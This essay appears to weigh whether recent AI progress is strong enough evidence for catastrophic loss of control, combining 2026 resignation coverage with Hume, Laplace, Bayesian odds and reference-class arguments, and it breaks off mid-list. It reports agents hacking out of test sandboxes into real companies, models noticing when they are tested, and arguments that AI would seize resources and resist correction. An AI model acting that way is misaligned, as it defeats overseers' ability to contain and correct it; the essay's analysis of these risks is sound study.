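# Do recent AI capability gains count as extraordinary evidence for catastrophic loss of control?

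## The warnings of September 2026 and the demand for evidence

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. It is catastrophic when the harm is vast and lasting, and the worst case is human extinction. Sean Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, has argued since at least 2008 that a sufficiently powerful AI could destroy all human life. For most of the years since, the argument circulated mainly among AI researchers and people who followed their work closely.

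The concern about catastrophic loss of control of AI reached a mass audience in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with a public warning about extinction, and several people who still worked there agreed with him. Critics answered that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a rule the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. They argued that neither the rapid progress of AI nor the fear felt by the people who build it is evidence of that kind. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what the warnings claimed, which varied more than the headlines suggested.

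### The terms of the dispute

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody is steering it, including whether it breaks rules or pursues aims that nobody gave it. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in a town, but a test of his skill with locks is very little evidence of whether he opens doors uninvited.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. For example, someone who asks an assistant to clear an inbox wants the messages answered and filed, so an assistant that deletes them all has followed the request literally without doing what the person intended.

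An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. An agent told to book a holiday searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes an agent as a loop. An ordinary program sends a description of the goal and the current situation to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and requests the next step. The program carries out whatever step the model returns, updates its record of the situation and repeats the process.

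Superintelligence is AI far more able than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program on a phone already beats any human player, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in fields such as law, biology and engineering. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. Many of the September warnings are based on this second idea, because the acceleration would leave people less and less time to notice and fix faults.

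### The resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining (the stage in which a language model learns from enormous quantities of text), most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no rival would be as careful and so they had to get there first.

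Coxon also predicted that AI models would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and would acquire real power and resources. Huamani (2026) quoted the passage for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon's most widely repeated line was that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He also wrote that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

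By 13 September the opening post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. More senior people had said much the same before to far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's larger audience does not make his claim more credible than the earlier ones.

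Coxon's thread made three claims that need different kinds of support. He was well placed to report that AI developers, his colleagues, hold this fear. He also accused the companies of behaving irresponsibly and forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030, but he supplied no evidence for either claim that an outsider could check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

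He gave his reasons in interviews. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day after the thread, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He added that AI models were becoming harder to monitor, that they could now detect when someone was testing them, and that a run of recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he said on CNN that he feared the use of AI to make itself more intelligent, not present models. These are reasons for concern, and people can investigate some of them, but they describe trends, and it is disputed whether those trends would lead to everyone's death.

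Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He gave no calculation or scenario to support the figure, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. On the missing plan, he is about as good a witness as exists, because he leads the work he was describing and the admission embarrassed his employer. But his testimony establishes only that a safeguard is missing, not whether anyone will build a superintelligence or how it would behave.

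Hubinger's claim also differs from the belief that Coxon reported. Coxon used the word "could", without a number, about the period up to the end of the decade, a little over four years away. Hubinger gave a number for the period up to 2036.

The third statement came from Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity. He made five points. AI developers believe that their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and the more senior they are, the more they worry. They carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. They cannot program an AI to behave as they want, as they can with ordinary software, and AIs often misbehave severely. Existing methods nudge AIs towards better behaviour without robustly aligning them, and the plan, such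 as it is, is to make AIs good enough at alignment work to align their successors. Finally, many staff want to slow down, and by September more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter to that end.

Marks was the only one of the three who cited recorded events. He wrote that AIs from several developers had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. He was referring to disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic had made about a week apart that summer. The AI company Hugging Face was among the targets. Outsiders can examine and debate such incidents in a way they cannot with a personal estimate, and the incidents bear on what AIs tend to do as well as what they can do.

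Others joined in over the following days. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". His colleague Anna Wang wrote that no viable scientific plan yet existed for the risks of self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly, but said he did not know what probability to put on literal extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, as saying that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal to pace AI development that ruled out halting it, and told CNN a day later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

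The replies corroborate Coxon's report about his colleagues fairly well. Some people suspected a sales pitch, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon had less to gain than most, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Goedecke adds that people in this circle were describing the same fear two decades ago, when there was no product to sell. Their sincerity doesn't show that the belief is true, as the critics argued.

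### The critics' argument

The most direct statement of the case against the warnings is The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), an essay that the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill published on 13 September. Cantrill attributes the figure of more than 10 per cent to Coxon as well as Hubinger, which is a slip, but his reasoning does not depend on it. Put in order, with some help from other critics, the argument runs as follows:

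1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. The claim that AI may well kill everyone within a decade is extraordinary.
3. Gains in AI capability are not extraordinary evidence for it.
4. Neither are incidents of misbehaviour, the fear of insiders or the opinions of experts.
5. So people should not believe the claim.

Cantrill states the first two premises explicitly. He writes that a claim that AI could kill thousands would already be extraordinary, and that this one is about the most extraordinary a technologist can make. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who make it, since the public cannot be expert in language models, bioweapons and critical infrastructure all at once.

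On the third premise, he complains that when people ask how the extinction would happen, the answers in his experience rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation". He cites Coxon, who mentioned infrastructure attacks and extinction-level bioweapons without elaborating. He also objects that engineering takes action in the physical world as well as intelligence, and that AI has only as much agency there as people permit. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) makes a narrower and, I think, more careful version of the objection.

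A benchmark score reflects how difficult a task an AI can complete under specified conditions. To predict the date of a catastrophe from rising scores, a forecaster also needs a causal model of the steps in between, which the benchmark does not provide.

The fourth premise combines several replies. Newport argues that the summer's hacks involved one narrow type of agent, whose builders had given it hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, placed few or no checks on its actions and let it run unsupervised for long periods. Cantrill worries that fear spreads faster than evidence, until people mistake the number of frightened experts for evidence. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies think, but sees less reason to credit those people with broad knowledge of how the world works outside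 their technical field.

The premises need testing one at a time, because a critic can be right about one and wrong about the next. Premises 3 and 4 set aside each kind of evidence separately, but the conclusion requires that all of it together falls short, and several weak clues can add up if they are independent. The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Should not believe" may mean that people should think the claim false, or only that they should not accept it until better evidence arrives. Cantrill writes that incredulity is warranted and that the public must demand evidence to match the claim, which fits the weaker reading better.

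Few of these critics think AI is safe. In October, Marcus told Fox Business that the technology will cost lives and called for more regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 and does not believe machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects them to do serious harm and wants the companies to stop building dangerous ones. Davila Montenegro thinks a credible mechanism of severe harm can justify precautions even without a precise probability.

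Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, criticizes the extinction claim more harshly than any of them, calling it preposterous. But he also notes that being disempowered is quite different from being dead, and he puts his own probability of disempowerment above zero. People who survived but could not correct or stop the AI systems around them would still have lost control, so a critic who rejects everything Coxon and Hubinger said about extinction still has the larger part of the question to answer.

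## What the rule about extraordinary claims requires

The idea behind the critics' first premise, the Sagan rule, comes from eighteenth-century arguments about miracles, though the rule is named after a twentieth-century astronomer. British writers debated whether eyewitness testimony could make it reasonable to believe that a man had walked on water or risen from the dead. David Deming's *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) quotes the clergyman Arthur Ashley Sykes, who wrote in 1740 that reports of extraordinary facts lose credibility without "extraordinary proof".

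### From miracles to flying saucers

The philosopher David Hume gave the argument its classic form in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. But experience has also taught them how nature behaves, so when someone reports that a dead man has come back to life, the two bodies of experience conflict. A reasonable listener then asks whether it is less likely that the event happened or that the witness lied or was mistaken. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

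Hume thought that testimony could meet this test. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers brought back the same story from everywhere, he thought that philosophers should accept it as certain and look for the cause. He also distinguished miracles from events that are merely unfamiliar. In Hume's view, an Indian prince who had never seen frost was right to want strong testimony before believing that water could freeze, even though it does. Hume explained that someone who has seen water only in a hot country has no experience of it in a Moscow winter, and so cannot be sure whether it freezes there.

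The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) that people sort possible events into classes and call an event extraordinary when its class contains very few of the possibilities. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls, the rest of them black, is extraordinary because people distinguish only two outcomes, white and black. Drawing the number 475,813 from a million numbers is just as improbable but surprises nobody, because no number stands out from the others. Laplace concluded that people need stronger proof of an event the more extraordinary it is, because witnesses may lie or be mistaken, and both explanations become more probable as the event itself becomes less probable.

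The modern wording comes from a 1975 letter by Marcello Truzzi, an American sociologist who co-founded an organization of sceptics the following year. He wrote that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), he explained that he meant a claim that is unexpected given current scientific theory, and that some claims are more extraordinary than others. He warned readers not to confuse this with how strange a claim feels. Most people find Bigfoot more bizarre than telepathy, but zoologists could fit a new species of ape into what they already know, whereas psychologists would have to rethink a great deal if telepathy were real.

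Sagan replaced "proof" with "evidence" in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. According to the Substack essay *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, he used the phrase again on his television series *Cosmos* in December 1980. He was writing about levitation, alien spacecraft and the belief that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids. As Deming points out, he never defined "extraordinary". He said that the burden of proof falls on those who propose an idea, but he also thought that scientists' hostility to novelty was as much a problem as public gullibility, and that extraordinary ideas deserved investigation.

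### Three things the rule could mean

Sagan's sentence can mean that an improbable claim needs strong evidence, that it needs a special kind of evidence, or that the people who make it have to supply the evidence. Cantrill's essay on the AI warnings combines the demand for strong evidence with the burden of proof, but the three meanings have different consequences.

Deming rejects the idea that extraordinary claims need a special kind of evidence, and he seems right, since scientists don't keep a separate category of observation for surprising claims. In his reading of Hume, extraordinary evidence means a very large number of observations. If people have watched a piece of lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead floats. He adds that novelty doesn't make a claim extraordinary unless massive evidence exists for its exact opposite. The countless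 stones that have fallen to the ground were never evidence against aeroplanes, because stones have no engines or wings. Deming's example of misuse is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. Critics called it extraordinary, although geologists had found iridium and tiny glass spheres in sediment of the right age.

The counting part of this account is less convincing. Hume tells his readers to subtract the smaller number of experiments from the larger, but his example of the eight dark days doesn't fit. People have lived through vastly more ordinary days than there could ever be reports of that darkness, yet he would have believed the reports because it would be so hard to explain them all if the darkness had never happened. Deming is also too generous to novelty. He denies that novelty alone makes a claim to have produced heat by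 cold fusion extraordinary, but a new device can conflict with well-tested theory before anyone has built it. Truzzi's standard, which compares a claim with what current theory leads people to expect, handles such cases better.

The first issue of Truzzi's journal, in 1978, opened by stating that the burden of proof lies with the claimant and grows in proportion to how extraordinary the claim is. But in a 1987 editorial in *Zetetic Scholar*, he complained that many self-described sceptics were abusing the principle. A sceptic who says only that a claim is unproved needs no evidence, but a critic who says it is false has also made a claim and must support it. For example, showing that the design of a telepathy experiment left room for cheating makes the experiment weaker evidence, but it does not show that anyone cheated. By the same standard, someone who responds to the AI warnings by asking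 for evidence has nothing to prove, while someone who says that AI will certainly remain under control needs strong evidence for that claim.

Pigliucci and Boudry observe that in disputes over pseudoscience each side often just assigns the burden of proof to the other, which amounts to little more than rhetoric, though they think Bayesian decision theory can make the concept rigorous. Even a fair allocation of the burden settles only who should supply the evidence. A claim with a 40 per cent chance of being true and one with a chance of one in a billion are both "unproved", and people may need to decide what to do about the first long before anyone proves it.

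### The arithmetic of strong evidence

The idea that improbable claims need strong evidence is the only one of the three that comes with numbers. It is a consequence of a theorem that carries the name of Thomas Bayes, a contemporary of Hume. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999, and a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The theorem then reads:

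posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before counting the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is nine times as probable if the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however dramatic the evidence is.

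Reaching Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent from a prior of 1 in 1,000 means raising the odds from 1:999 to 1:9, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 ÷ 9, or 111. If the prior is 5 per cent, the odds start at 1:19 and the ratio needed is 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 999,999 |
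| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 |
| 1 in 20 (5%) | 2.1 | 19 |

Few people would call a likelihood ratio of 2.1 extraordinary evidence, but a ratio of 111 is high for any single observation about a disputed subject. So two people can apply the Sagan rule correctly to the same claim, and one will need very strong evidence while the other needs very little.

Two people can agree about the evidence and still end up far apart because they started with different priors. If both think the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the person who started at 1 in 1,000 ends at about 1 per cent, and the person who started at 5 per cent ends at about 34 per cent. Each may suspect the other of misreading the evidence. The dispute about AI may partly be a disagreement about priors rather than about anything that happened in 2026, although which prior suits AI is a separate problem.

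The strength of evidence needed also depends on how high a probability it has to support. Hubinger's figure for extinction is below an even chance. For someone who starts at 1 in 1,000, reaching his figure takes one-ninth of the likelihood ratio needed to reach an even chance.

The formula doesn't determine what the prior should be. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), a hostile critique of Hume's essay, John Earman notes that two people can assign different probabilities without breaking any rule of the calculus. He adds that past frequencies may help to settle the matter, if there is a record of them and people can agree on which cases to count. But a person whose prior is zero could never learn otherwise, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Earman refuses to assign a prior of zero even to visits by aliens.

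### How ordinary evidence can be strong

Ordinary evidence can be enough to support a very improbable claim. Richard Price, a contemporary of Hume whose reply Earman reprints, showed this by imagining a newspaper that is right only two times in three. If it prints the result of a lottery, readers readily believe it, although the odds against that particular result were thousands to one. A reader who rejected every report of something less likely than a newspaper error would have to reject nearly all the news, including the two thirds that was true.

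A calculation shows why the readers are right. Suppose a box holds 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness who misreports one draw in ten announces number 79. If 79 was drawn, the chance that she would say so is 90 per cent. If another number was drawn, she would have to make a mistake and also pick 79 from the 999 wrong numbers, and the chance of that is 1 in 9,990. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 9 to 1 that 79 was drawn, so her report is 90 per cent credible, the same as her general record.

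But Price went too far when he said that improbability as such never weakens honest testimony. In another case, the tickets are replaced with 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports that the ball drawn was white. The chance that she would say "white" is again 90 per cent if the ball was white, but it is 10 per cent if the ball was black, because white is the only wrong answer she could give. The likelihood ratio falls to 9, and Earman calculates the probability that the ball was white as 1 in 112.

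The witness and the prior are the same in both cases, but her report is 90 per cent likely to be true in one and less than 1 per cent likely in the other. The cases differ in how easily a false report could have looked the same as the true one. Earman concludes that the answer for miracles depends on the details of the case. The same is presumably true of other surprising claims.

Strong evidence of the lottery type is common. In *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu gives the example of a stranger asking his name. Before he answers, the odds that he is called Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Afterwards, the stranger would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driving licence would confirm the name. His two-word answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. A reply titled *weak evidence is common* adds that one observation can be strong evidence for one claim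 and weak evidence for another. If someone is asked whether he is evil and says no, his answer is fairly strong evidence that he speaks English but very little evidence that he isn't evil.

These examples are a limited guide to AI forecasts because they involve reports of existing facts. The lottery witness is persuasive because the draw caused her report, just as Xu's name caused Xu's answer. If she announced next week's winning number, her excellent record of reporting draws would give us no reason to believe her. A forecast of AI catastrophe can still have good evidence, but that evidence has to consist of things that have already happened, together with reasons to think they lead to catastrophe.

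Several modest pieces of independent evidence can also make a strong case, because their likelihood ratios multiply. If a second witness to the urn independently reports a white ball, the two ratios of 9 multiply to 81, and the probability rises from under 1 per cent to 7.5 per cent. With a third witness it is 42 per cent, and with a fourth 87 per cent. Seven independent clues with a ratio of only 2 each give 128, which is more than the 111 needed to get from 1 in 1,000 to 10 per cent. Earman shows that each witness need only be more likely to make the report if the event happened than if it didn't, even if the witness is wrong more often than right.

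This argument depends on the reports being independent, which means that once we know whether the event happened, one witness's report makes another's no more or less likely. Earman notes that large numbers of Americans say aliens have abducted them, and that many draw similar pictures of their captors. He regards the similarity as evidence of the influence of television and other media. If ten people tell the same story because they watched the same programme, their ten reports may be no stronger evidence than one. Cantrill's worry that fear is spreading from person to person among AI researchers is likewise a worry about independence.

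### Why a single report can carry only so much

The best defence of the Sagan rule is that the rate of false reports limits how strong any report can be as evidence. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the report if the claim is true, which can't exceed 1, by its probability if the claim is false. If fraud, error and wishful reading would produce a given kind of report one time in a hundred, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. Even a flawless-looking report of that kind would raise a claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to only about 9 per cent.

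There is an especially low limit on how strongly a report can support a surprising claim, because surprising claims attract false reports. Hume thought that people enjoy wonder and like to pass it on. His example was country gossip, in which two young people of equal rank could hardly meet twice before the whole neighbourhood said they were engaged. Price disagreed with Hume on other points but accepted this one. He would believe without hesitation a report that number 1,500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but he would hesitate over number 1, which is equally probable but makes a better story. He would also doubt a man who reported that the number his friends had just bet on had come up, unless the man didn't know about the bet.

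Laplace calculated how much a motive can matter. Suppose the lottery witness stands to gain if people think 79 was drawn, so that when she deceives she picks that number one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The likelihood ratio of her report falls from 8,991 to 81, and its credibility falls from 90 per cent to 7.5 per cent, even though the chance of drawing 79 is the same.

This is also what is right about demanding a special kind of evidence. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, a 2007 blog post, defends the rule on the grounds that people already know a good deal about the world and that some evidence is better than other evidence. The first is an argument about priors and the second is about likelihood ratios. Parapsychologists used to protest that their experiments already had stricter controls than most of psychology, and Truzzi replied, "Of course!" Strict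 controls make a positive result less likely when there is no real effect, which raises the ceiling on the likelihood ratio.

Critics can abuse this defence too. Truzzi objected to those who presumed fraud just because a result was strange. He was only partly right, because suspicion can be reasonable without any sign of cheating. In the urn example, once the witness says "white", the probability that she is wrong rises from 10 per cent to over 99 per cent because white balls are so rare. But a critic cannot reasonably keep suspecting a fault after someone has checked for it and found nothing.

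Laplace, who was as strict as anyone about extraordinary claims, described how a sceptic could come to accept one. He wrote that nobody would take a man's word that he had thrown a hundred dice and seen them all land on the same face. But spectators who saw it themselves, examined the circumstances carefully and called in other people to look should then accept it without hesitation.

### The form of the rule that survives

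The rule is defensible as a requirement on the amount of evidence. The lower a claim's prior probability, the larger the combined likelihood ratio of the evidence must be to raise the claim to a given probability. The evidence can be of any kind and may look quite ordinary. It is strong if it would rarely have appeared had the claim been false, and the likelihood ratios of separate pieces multiply to the extent that the pieces are independent.

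Both sides have obligations under this form of the rule. A critic who invokes it has to say roughly how improbable the claim is and why, because calling the claim extraordinary asserts a low prior without defending it. Earman thinks reports of miracles and alien abductions deserve little credence, but he says that backing up such an opinion takes difficult empirical work, not "pompous solemnities about extraordinary claims requiring extraordinary proofs".

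People who warn of catastrophe need to explain how much less likely each piece of their evidence would be in a future where people stay in control. They would expect to see rising benchmark scores, break-ins by agents and frightened insiders on the way to a catastrophe, but much of this evidence might also appear on the way to the safer future.

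## Whether catastrophic loss of control is an extraordinary claim

The debate over the AI warning involves several claims of very different strength, and the weakest has already come true. The critics' second premise treats these claims as a single extraordinary one.

### From a brief escape to extinction

The claims run roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. An AI system acts against people's intentions, and for a time nobody stops it.
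2. A disaster follows, with deaths or damage on a large scale.
3. People permanently lose the power to correct or stop AI systems.
4. Everyone dies.

The agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 made the first claim true. The third and fourth claims differ more than they seem to. In *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical analysis of how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe two outcomes just short of extinction. In one, the human population falls drastically for thousands of years. In the other, people live on but can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count it as a failure to survive if AI systems merely hold political power and leave people free in their private lives. They note that "the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability".

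If an AI escapes control and kills everyone, people have also lost control permanently, so the fourth claim cannot be more probable than the third. Evidence for a weak claim raises the probability of a stronger one by only a limited amount. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave a temporary escape a probability of 80 per cent and extinction through loss of control 1 per cent. If she then learns only that an escape has happened, her probability of extinction should rise from 1 per cent to 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 per cent. She should raise it further only if she also learns something about the later steps, such as how hard the agent was to stop.

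Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade is compatible with thinking that people will probably survive. A 2025 Substack essay, also titled *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, disputes the claim that AI will "probably kill everyone". Even a complete refutation of that claim would not show that Hubinger's figure is wrong.

The more modest claim needs less evidence, but it is harder to test. If everyone is still alive in 2037, someone who put the risk at 10 per cent will have given that outcome a probability of 90 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for someone who put the risk at zero. The likelihood ratio between them is only 1.1. The date, however, means the claim needs more evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will ever cause extinction reaches 10 per cent by 2036 only by placing half of that risk in the next ten years.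 Cappelen and his co-authors consider a period of a few thousand years, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

### Fears that came to nothing

Before looking at the evidence for a claim, people usually estimate its probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. But AI resembles several sets of cases, and they suggest very different priors.

Sceptics often start by arguing that predictions of human extinction have never been correct, so new ones are dubious. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out this argument and accepts it as a valid induction, but considers it weak because it naively extends a past trend. The AI forecasts do share features with the earlier predictions, including total destruction and, in Coxon's case, a deadline. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has exploited a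 long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. If he is right, people would find the forecast compelling whether or not it was true.

Past failed predictions of doom are a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that someone is predicting it, but they aren't much of a reason to think the hazard is small. Many prophets also relied on revelation, whereas the AI argument is about machines that people can test.

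Past panics over technology are a flawed comparison, although they look like a closer match. Victorian doctors wrongly speculated that the jolting of railway carriages drove passengers mad, but they feared for the passengers, not the species. The class also has a selection problem, because people call a fear a panic only once it has proved unfounded. This excludes leaded petrol and tobacco, whose dangers were real. People usually include the millennium bug because the New Year was uneventful, although programmers had spent years fixing the bug beforehand.

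Physics provides better cases. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the heat would ignite the atmosphere. As The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts, Hans Bethe had calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. Decades later, a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State raised similar fears. According to *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on cosmic risks, these fears prompted a detailed technical report on whether collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, a "strangelet" that converted ordinary matter into strange matter, or a change in the vacuum that spread outwards at the speed of light.

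These fears were as large as the fear about AI, and they too turned out to be wrong. But physicists dismissed them with calculations based on thoroughly tested theories, not by pointing to earlier false alarms. Nobody has a theory that well tested for calculating what a superintelligence would do, so the fear about AI can't yet be dismissed in the same way.

No technology has ever killed everyone. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a figure like Hubinger's therefore has no data behind it. Gold points out that epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms during the Covid pandemic. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one.

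If something has happened in none of *n* trials, and nothing else is known about it, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten seriously dangerous inventions without an extinction therefore give a prior of 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. A hundred give about 1 per cent, and 10,000 inventions of every kind give about 0.01 per cent. The prior depends almost entirely on whether AI belongs with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses or with zips and bicycles, which is what people are arguing about.

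Laplace's rule also puts the probability of catastrophe on the high side, because it starts by treating every possible rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, which few people would do for extinction. Still, few inventions have seriously been thought capable of ending humanity, and such a short record of survival cannot by itself justify an estimate as low as one in a million.

### What survivors cannot count

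Another difficulty with the empty record is that people will never find a human extinction in their past, however dangerous that past was, because they wouldn't exist if one had happened. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies this point to cosmic disasters, and *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates it with a simple model of events such as asteroid impacts.

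Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe strikes, and *Q* the probability that human beings still exist afterwards. Observers can exist in two ways. Either no catastrophe struck, which has a probability of 1 − *P*, or one struck and they came through it, which has a probability of *PQ*. So the probability that observers find a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors who estimated the risk directly from their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If *Q* is zero, they will find no catastrophe in that history, whatever *P* is.

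The selection effect makes a reassuring record less reassuring, but it isn't evidence of danger, so the prior has to come from somewhere else. The effect is also much weaker for the lesser claims on the scale. If an earlier machine had permanently taken power from people, or an industrial accident had killed a tenth of humanity, many people would have survived to record it. Neither has happened, which is real evidence against the lesser claims. It is even a little evidence against extinction, since we would expect technologies capable of killing everyone to kill a great many people more often than they killed everyone.

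### Displaced species and machines that act

Those who argue for a higher prior compare AI with a more capable species arriving among less capable ones. Many of the largest land animals went extinct after people reached Australia and the Americas, although researchers disagree about how much of this the climate explains. People mostly wanted food and land rather than to exterminate anything, and the animals could not stop them. The comparison depends on AI also being more capable than people and competing with them for resources.

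But people build AI systems, choose how to train them and test them before release, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Most of the species that people overpowered also still exist. Chimpanzees, for example, survive in forests that people could clear, and they have no say in whether people do so. The animal comparison therefore supports a permanent loss of power more strongly than extinction, and a warning that goes straight from "they will be cleverer than us" to "we will all die" leaves out the more common outcome, in which the weaker species survives without power.

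Conquests of one human society by another are closer to the AI case in one respect, since both sides can plan and bargain. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to an objection to drawing the worst conclusion from such cases. A state that seeks power need not destroy every competitor, because it may care at least a little about people in other states. Similarly, an AI might want power, but not strongly enough to cause extinction. However, it is uncertain whether an AI would have even that much concern for people, and human conquerors belonged to the same species as the people they conquered.

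Some people doubt that AI belongs with earlier technologies, because it can act by itself. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people will build agents that pursue goals, that they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the agents will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve them. Railways and dams can fail, but they can't pursue goals or try to get around people's efforts to fix them.

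This is a strong reason not to be reassured by the record of older machines, but it doesn't provide another base rate, because something without precedent has no past frequency. AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that AI may not tend to have bad goals, and people still decide how much access to give it.

Forecasters sometimes call this exchange reference class tennis, since either side can always respond with a different reference class. *Extraordinary claims*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, offers a way to judge such disputes. In its example, a forecast of record summer heat in an imaginary country called Freedonia conflicts with the country's usual weather but may follow from how carbon dioxide behaves. The entry gives priority to the regularity closer to the start of the causal chain, here the behavior of carbon dioxide. The amount of infrared light that carbon dioxide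 lets through varies far less than summer temperatures, so people can rely on it even when it predicts something new.

Bethe's calculation had the same advantage, although its result was reassuring. For AI, neither side can point to a regularity about training and goals that is nearly as precise. People use the reference classes in the meantime, but these are too loose to justify a prior near zero or near certainty.

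### The case for calling AI danger ordinary

One LessWrong post tries to turn the Sagan rule round. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that AI ruin follows from five simple premises, and that safety is therefore the extreme position:

1. AI gets better and never worse, because research accumulates.
2. Greater intelligence always helps in the real world.
3. Nobody knows how to align AI with complex human values.
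4. Resources are finite, so AI will compete with people for them.
5. Nobody can stop an AI that is more intelligent than people.

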